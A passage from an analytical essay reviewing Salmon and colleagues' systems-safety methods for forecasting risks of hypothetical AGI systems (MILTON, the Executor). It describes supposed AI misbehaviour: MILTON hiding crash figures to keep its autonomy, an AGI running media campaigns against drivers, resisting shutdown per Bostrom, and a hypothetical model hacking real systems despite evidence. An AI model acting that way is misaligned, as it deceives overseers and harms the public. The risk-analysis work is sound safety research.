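| Economic performance | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Self-preservation by MILTON | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Most of these risks are ordinary. If MILTON gets no traffic data, there will be congestion, and if car makers get no crash data, they will not design safer cars. The 73 public relations risks are less obvious. The researchers argue that if the public hears too little about MILTON's performance, it may come to distrust the system, and a government might then remove it even though it was working. They say earlier research on AGI risk had not identified this kind of problem, probably because it rarely considered an AGI that had a particular job and was accountable to the public.

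It is hard to tell from the counts which risks matter most, because the study does not rank them by likelihood or severity. A link that carries many pieces of information also produces more rows. The researchers describe harm to learning and improvement as a core finding, but they coded 362 of the 363 risks as harming the improvement of MILTON, the road system or both, so this label doesn't help anyone decide what to fix first.

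The 21 risks about human control have a different weakness. EAST-BL shows the consequences of a missing message but not why it went missing, so a cut cable and a deceitful AI produce the same row in the table, even though they would need very different remedies. When the researchers discuss deceit, they draw on AI safety writing, in particular the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a sufficiently intelligent agent will tend to acquire resources and resist being switched off, whatever its main goal. Their suggestion that MILTON might hide rising crash figures to avoid losing some of its autonomy is reasonable, but it comes from Bostrom's argument rather than the EAST-BL analysis.

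The choice of information nodes also affects which risks the analysis can find. The 41 items in the information network include MILTON's plans, its awareness and its "imagination", meaning its simulations of different courses of action. The team could find a risk in the controllers not seeing those simulations only because it had already decided that they should see them. This is quite useful for writing a specification, because it gives anyone building such a system a list of what the controllers need to see, but it is weaker as a forecast.

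The most original idea in *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* came from the network with its links intact. The researchers noticed that MILTON would probably have no direct connection to cyclists, motorcyclists or pedestrians, so it would have to influence them through phone apps, news media and social media. Personal apps scored highest of all the agents on every measure of connectedness. An AGI pursuing safer roads might therefore run a media campaign against human drivers, or press insurers to raise those drivers' premiums. An analyst who looked only at MILTON's software could easily miss this possibility.

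### What the study left out

Nobody outside the team checked the networks or the risks. The researchers justify this by saying that several of them helped develop the method, they know road safety well, and no experts on AGI road management exist because nobody is building such a system. The last point is only partly convincing, because the same group had asked outside specialists to check its Australian road model, which also covered new technology. Traffic engineers or AI researchers could have checked the MILTON analysis.

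The researchers also did not examine the risks of connecting MILTON to the internet, such as cyberattacks, explaining that they were interested in whether information gets through, not how. This is still a large omission because MILTON communicates with the public through apps and social media.

Finally, they left out links between agents other than MILTON, such as those between drivers and self-driving cars, and they acknowledge that this hid further emergent risks. The paper's numbers conflict with this description of the network. With 33 agents, MILTON could have at most 32 links going out and 32 coming in, and those 64 links would give a density of about 0.06. The paper reports 546 links and a density of 0.51.

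The figures for individual agents fit the larger network. By these figures, the police send information to 26 other agents and receive it from 28, which would be impossible if each agent were linked only to MILTON. MILTON sends information to 19 agents and receives it from 12, a total of 31 links. Most likely, the team drew the full network, used it to calculate the statistics, and then broke only MILTON's links. That would also fit the 222 risks, at about seven for each of MILTON's 31 links. If so, the team has already drawn roughly 515 links that it has not broken, and an analyst would look there for trouble that MILTON causes indirectly.

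### The Executor and its broken nodes

For the Executor, Salmon's group began with Work Domain Analysis (WDA). *A Task Complexity Analysis Method to Study the Emergency Situation*, a study of automated metros, explains that WDA models what a system could do within its constraints, including things nobody expected, rather than what people actually do in it. This makes WDA suitable for a system nobody has used yet.

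A WDA map has five levels. For the ambulance service in the STPA example, the top level would hold the service's purpose, to save lives. The second would hold the values used to judge the service, such as fast response and equal treatment of all districts. The third would hold functions such as dispatching, the fourth what the equipment can do, such as carry a patient, and the fifth the ambulances and tablets. Links upwards from an item show why it is there, and links downwards show how the service achieves it, but the map does not show who does what.

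The "broken nodes" extension, WDA-BN, applies the reasoning of EAST-BL to the items on this map. The analyst supposes that one item fails and works out what happens to the others. For example, if the ambulance service's AI disregarded equal treatment of districts, it could improve its average response time by keeping every ambulance in the crowded city centre, but people in the outer suburbs would wait longer. This could happen even if every message got through and all the equipment worked. Such a conflict is easier to spot on a map that includes goals and values than on a diagram of who talks to whom.

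In *Pathways to Failure*, Salmon, Lenne and colleagues had earlier used the same kind of map to predict accidents at railway level crossings. They called forecasting accidents "the final frontier for safety science" and recommended comparing such predictions with real events. This can be done for level crossings, which have had many accidents, but not for an imagined aircraft.

Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2022), in *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, applied WDA-BN to the Executor. They concluded that the most critical risks arise when the AGI pursues its goals at the expense of other things the system should value, or becomes so intelligent that people can no longer manage it, rather than when it performs badly. In the MILTON study, by contrast, most of the risks were that the roads would work less well. The two systems do different jobs, but the methods probably explain part of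 the difference, since EAST-BL derives every risk from something going missing.

In 2024 Salmon and colleagues analysed the Executor with both methods and sorted the risks into five categories: sub-optimal performance (the system does its job poorly), goal alignment, super-intelligence, over-control and enfeeblement. Goal alignment and super-intelligence cover the two dangers that the earlier paper had called most critical. Enfeeblement is a term AI safety researchers use for people losing the ability to manage without the machine.

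Salmon and colleagues think that the defence industry's existing design processes can handle most of the performance risks, but that the other four categories need new controls. They also say that conventional safety management has never encountered two of these categories, goal alignment and super-intelligence. This is easy to accept for super-intelligence but more doubtful for goal alignment, because drift, as Rasmussen described it, also comes from pursuing other goals at the expense of safety. Safety managers have dealt with that for decades, though in companies where managers work at human speed and inspectors can demand to see records.

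## The case for forecasting AGI failures, and its tests

Nobody can check the MILTON and Executor forecasts against events, so the case for them rests on a general argument and on tests of the methods in other settings. Salmon's group has made the argument in pieces over several years. Assembled, it has four steps:

1. Accidents emerge from interactions, so inspecting a system's parts is not enough to prevent them.
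2. The conditions behind accidents recur from one industry to another.
3. Analysts can model interactions before anyone builds the system.
4. Controls on AGI must exist before AGI does.

### Interactions and the machine itself

Salmon made the point about interactions for a general audience in February 2025, in an article that the University of the Sunshine Coast (UniSC) republished as *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths*. One of the five myths is that AI creates risk by itself. Salmon argues that an AI is one component among people, organisations, data and procedures, and that safety depends on how they all interact. Salmon also says that researchers have done little work on how AI systems interact with each other, and that these interactions will matter more as AI agents spread.

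Moerdijk and Tempe both fit this view. But "myth" is too strong, because the same article lists deceit, hacking and self-preservation among the behaviours of existing AI systems. A system that deceives its supervisors would be dangerous almost anywhere, and its developers might discover the deceit by testing it in isolation. Salmon's argument is a good reason to study interactions too, but the machine's own behaviour remains important.

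### The systems thinking tenets

The claim that accidents share underlying conditions rests partly on the merged AcciMap of 23 analyses and partly on a list of "systems thinking tenets". In *Back to the future*, Grant, Salmon and colleagues (2018) searched the most cited systems models of accidents, by Rasmussen, Leveson, Erik Hollnagel, Charles Perrow and Sidney Dekker, for shared beliefs that might help to predict accidents. They found 27 and took them to a workshop of specialists. Later studies used a set of 15. One of the 15 is coupling, or how tightly the parts of a system depend on one another, which affects how fast trouble spreads.

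Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021), in *Complexity theory in accident causation*, used AcciMap to look for the 15 tenets in 11 catastrophes. They concluded that the tenets seem to contribute to accidents, but the analysis also led them to question whether AcciMap was adequate for the task. Salmon, Hulme and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a unified model of accident causation*, then asked experts to review the list in a three-round Delphi study, in which participants comment on successive drafts until they largely agree. The experts cut the 15 tenets to 14 and judged ten of them important for a unified model of accidents.

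Agreement among experts and a match with past disasters are both worth having, but neither shows that the tenets predict anything. To forecast from a condition, an analyst also needs to know how common it is where nothing goes wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this plain:

new odds of an accident = old odds × (share of accident cases with the condition ÷ share of safe cases with it)

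If tight coupling preceded every catastrophe but was also present in 90% of organisations that never have one, finding it would raise the odds of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to only about 1 in 900, too small an increase to be a useful warning. The tenets are especially prone to this problem because Salmon and colleagues describe them as features that interact to create both safety and accidents. Grant and colleagues had recognised the problem and concluded that each tenet needed a safe and an unsafe form to be useful for prediction. They also recommended testing whether the tenets can predict accidents at all.

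### Modelling a system that nobody has built

In *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021) tried out the idea of analysing AGI in advance on "Prometheus", a hypothetical AGI invented by the physicist Max Tegmark. They considered 15 categories of human factors method and found that every category could contribute to the design of such a system, though some methods needed extending. Because they are specialists assessing their own field's methods, this finding is better read as a research agenda than as evidence that the methods are useful.

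The group's literature review gives stronger evidence of a gap in the research on AGI risk. For *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), McLean, Read and colleagues searched three databases in August 2020 and ended up with 16 peer-reviewed articles. Eight were philosophical discussions and five used some kind of modelling. Only three of the 16 described what the AGI was supposed to do. They argue that nobody can accurately forecast a system's risks without specifying its goals and tasks, and their later study of MILTON specified both.

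The count may be incomplete because the review excluded books, preprints and conference papers. McLean and colleagues acknowledge that computer scientists normally publish new work at conferences, so the review may have missed a good deal of technical research. The need for a specification also limits the forecasts, because researchers have to invent an AGI in enough detail to analyse, and a forecast can be no better than the system they invent.

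In 2023 Salmon called forecasting emergent risks a key strength of human factors. Salmon named five methods for doing this, of which Net-HARMS is the most directly aimed at risks that combine. Clare Dallat, Salmon and Natassia Goode designed it. An analyst lists the tasks in a system, links the ones that depend on each other and works out what could go wrong with each task. The analyst then considers how each of those risks would affect the linked tasks.

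In the ambulance example, the crews' task of reporting their status is linked to the AI's task of choosing a crew. One risk is that crews press "free" too early. If the AI then learns from its records that crews near the hospital are slow to set off, it may stop choosing them, and patients who live beside the hospital will wait for an ambulance from across the city. A list of separate faults could easily omit this interaction.

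Salmon's colleagues disagree about how much forecasting is possible. In *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics* (Salmon, Read and colleagues, 2020), seven researchers each gave their view. Salmon thought the methods could not predict when or where something would happen, but could identify the kinds of behaviour a system might show. Gemma Read accepted broad predictions of that kind but thought specific ones were impossible, and that believing in them could give organisations a false sense of security. Guy Walker, one of EAST's developers, thought that for fast-changing problems with many components, the number of methods capable of meaningful prediction was "virtually nil".

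The seven also jointly acknowledged that methods such as EAST and STAMP produce static outputs, which cannot validly predict how a system will behave after an intervention. This matters a great deal for AGI because every safety control is an intervention. An analyst might identify a real risk and propose a sensible control, but the method cannot show whether the control will work or merely move the risk elsewhere.

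### Controls before AGI

UniSC's project page, *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence*, divides the necessary controls into three groups:

- **Controls on developers**, to ensure that the people who design AGI systems create safe ones.
- **Controls inside the AGI**, such as morals, "common sense", operating procedures and decision rules.
- **Controls in the wider system**, such as regulation, codes of practice, monitoring, maintenance and infrastructure.

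The methods in this programme are most useful for analysing the wider system. A control structure can show that a country has no regulator for some activity, and an EAST network can show what information a human controller needs. Neither explains how to give a machine morals. Computer scientists have not solved that problem, and a specification that calls for "common sense" leaves nearly all of the work to them. Salmon's 2025 article is more concrete about the wider system, arguing that regulation alone will not be enough and that training, performance measurement and incident reporting are also needed.

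To explain why this work must happen in advance, McLean and colleagues take up Nick Bostrom's argument that people will have only one chance to manage AGI properly, because it will improve itself so quickly that the first version is soon obsolete. They add that the first controls may become ineffective for the same reason. This supports starting early, but it also makes early analysis less useful, since controls based on a drawing of the first version are the ones that would stop working.

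In 2023, Tony Carden, a co-author of the Prometheus paper, instead expected AI to become general step by step, with analysts assessing the new interactions each time a system gained a new function. The methods would then be much more useful, because there would always be a real system to study, but the argument from a single chance would lose most of its force, since the urgency is greatest if AGI arrives suddenly.

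The papers also assumed that there was time before AGI arrived. McLean and colleagues cited estimates that AI would pass human-level intelligence between 2040 and 2070, and UniSC's project page calls arrival by 2050 the consensus. In 2026 some AI leaders said that AGI had already arrived. Researchers have never agreed on a definition of AGI, so whether this is true depends partly on the definition used. Even so, some highly capable AI now exists for analysts to study.

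### What the tests measured

*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) compared STPA, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS. It examined whether people identified the same risks on two occasions, and how well those risks matched a reference analysis. Reliability and validity were weak to moderate for all three methods. People identified the most risks with STPA, but no method was significantly better than the others.

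In *Testing the Reliability and Validity of Net-HARMS* (2021), the same five researchers call the reference a "gold standard" and give the scoring formula, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It uses four counts: hits (H), the risks on both lists; misses (M), those only on the reference list; false alarms (F), those only on the analyst's list; and correct rejections (C), those on neither.

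MCC = (H × C − F × M) ÷ √((H + F)(H + M)(C + F)(C + M))

A perfect match scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. If the reference contains 40 of 100 candidate risks and an analyst picks 30, of which 20 match, the result is 20 hits, 20 misses, 10 false alarms and 50 correct rejections, for a score of about 0.36. Many researchers would call this weak to moderate, and the analyst has missed half of the risks in the reference.

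Net-HARMS scored weak to moderate here too, although the two papers are so alike that they may report the same experiment. Hulme and colleagues tested the reliability of accident-analysis methods with 30 experts and found scores in a similar range. Analysts predicting failures may therefore be no less consistent than analysts explaining past accidents, but neither group is consistent enough for an organisation to rely on one person's list.

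In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode compared analyses by two groups of participants with an expert analysis that Dallat and Salmon had prepared and other specialists had reviewed. Individuals in both groups did poorly, but pooling each group's analyses was a partial remedy that improved validity significantly.

Some of this improvement is simple arithmetic. If each analyst independently finds 30% of the expected risks, ten of them will together find 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. False alarms also accumulate, but specialists who reviewed the ones in this study thought some might be credible risks. If they are, analysts using Net-HARMS found real risks that the experts had missed, and the test wrongly counted those findings as errors. Scoring against an expert's list tends to penalize the unexpected discoveries that make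 forecasting worthwhile.

Salmon argued in 2020 that disagreement between analysts can be useful, because a front-line worker, a manager and a regulator each know a different part of the system. The MILTON study did not take full advantage of this, because McLean alone broke the links. Dallat and colleagues' findings suggest that several people should do the analysis separately and then combine their lists.

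Hulme and colleagues, like Dallat and colleagues, tested concurrent validity, which is agreement with a standard available at the time. A forecast needs predictive validity, which is agreement with what happens afterwards, but neither group compared its forecasts with later accidents. The developers of Net-HARMS did compare the risks from their first case study with accident data. That is a better check than an expert's opinion, but it can only show that the method covers the kinds of accident a field has already had, and AGI has no accident record.

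Researchers can test predictions about smaller systems against what people later do. Neville Stanton pointed out in 2020 that some older methods had predicted errors people then made with a device, and that predictions about drivers using in-car technology had held up reasonably well in a simulator. Stanton also wrote that researchers who cannot validate their methods "should not be making predictions". By that standard, the MILTON results, which Stanton helped to produce, are better described as a list of possibilities than as predictions. A fairer test would be to forecast an AI agent's failures before a company deploys it, seal the forecast, and compare it with a year of incident reports.

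### Doubts among Salmon's co-authors

In 2023 Salmon and nine other human factors researchers independently answered the same three questions about AGI, and several of their answers amount to objections to the programme.

McLean was concerned about speed as well as hierarchies. Most human factors methods produce a static picture and take a long time to apply, while an AGI may learn and improve itself quickly. McLean wanted methods that analysts can run on a computer through many simulations. Salmon agrees, and the group's main answer is to combine several methods and add simulation. The two techniques that come up repeatedly are agent-based modelling, which gives simulated people or machines simple rules and lets them interact, and system dynamics, which traces how quantities change through feedback.

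The example of cyclists who learn that automated cars always stop shows what simulation could add. Suppose, for illustration, that a share *p* of cars are automated and that the share of cyclists who pull out in front of traffic rises to match it. The chance that a given cyclist pulls out in front of an ordinary car is then *p* × (1 − *p*). It is zero when no cars are automated, peaks at a quarter when half are, and falls back to zero when all are. A static diagram can show that cyclists adapt, but this model also indicates when the danger peaks. This prediction depends on an assumption about how fast cyclists learn, which researchers could check by watching cyclists. The equivalent assumptions about an AGI's behaviour would be guesses.

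Combining methods has a firmer basis. The AcciMap and STAMP studies of the Sewol ferry shared as little as 8% of their causal factors, so using both would have produced a much longer list. It would also have taken longer, which worsens the speed problem McLean raised unless software does much of the analysis. Carden suggested using AI for this. People would certainly struggle with the volume, since 100 risks can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

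Peter Hancock, who had co-written the 2021 call for human factors to help design AGI, was more pessimistic two years later. Hancock argued that companies adopt human-centred design when it helps profits, and that professional standards take too long to write. Hancock expected the discipline to be a "laudable, logical, but little‐felt influence". Salmon and Catherine Burns, another of the ten, replied in effect that human factors researchers should join AI development teams and publish where computer scientists will read them. That is sensible advice, but it depends on the developers' cooperation. Salmon has also reported that many accident investigators still use older methods, and AI companies will probably be harder to persuade to adopt the newest ones.

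Nancy Cooke thought AGI was impossible because people and machines are intelligent in different ways, and saw its pursuit as a distraction from narrow AI that complements human abilities. That difference is a stronger objection to copying the human mind than to building AGI as Salmon defines it, by the range of tasks it can do. AI systems have also taken on a much wider range of work since Cooke wrote. In any case, an analyst can apply EAST or STPA to a capable AI without deciding whether it is AGI.

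Missy Cummings, a robotics professor, was more worried that people would trust narrow AI as if it were AGI, like the Tesla drivers who climbed into the back seat while the car drove itself. In his 2025 article, Salmon accepts that current AI already does serious harm. Misplaced trust also involves an interaction between a person and a machine, which systems methods should be good at finding. Cummings's objection therefore counts more against applying these methods to imaginary systems than against the methods themselves.

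### Links that nobody drew

In EAST-BL, the analyst removes links that should exist, but the method has no step for adding links that should not exist. Simulation does not fix this limitation.

A hypothetical case shows why forecasting failures matters. A company tests how well an AI model can hack and tells the model that all its targets are simulated. But someone has misconfigured the test, so the model is connected to the internet and breaks into a real company's systems.

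An analyst preparing for such a test would probably draw a diagram of the model, the simulated targets and the staff running the test. By breaking the links between them, the analyst might find that staff could fail to receive a report on the network settings, if the diagram included that report. The analyst would not find a connection to real companies, because neither the connection nor the companies would be on the diagram.

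Analysts could extend EAST-BL by adding links as well as removing them. In MILTON's social network, they could take each of the 510 possible links that the study did not report and ask what would happen if it appeared. This would take about as long as breaking every link in the network, and they would still miss anything that was not on the diagram.

STPA might do better because it starts from losses instead of links. An analyst who listed "the model damages a real system" as a loss would have to ask what keeps the model isolated and how staff would know if the isolation failed. However, the case was invented to make this point, so it is weak evidence for STPA. STPA can also describe the model's own part in the break-in. The model might find evidence that its targets are real and discount it, which in STPA's terms means keeping a false process model despite feedback that could correct it.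 The break-in would then require both the accidental connection and a model that continued despite the evidence.
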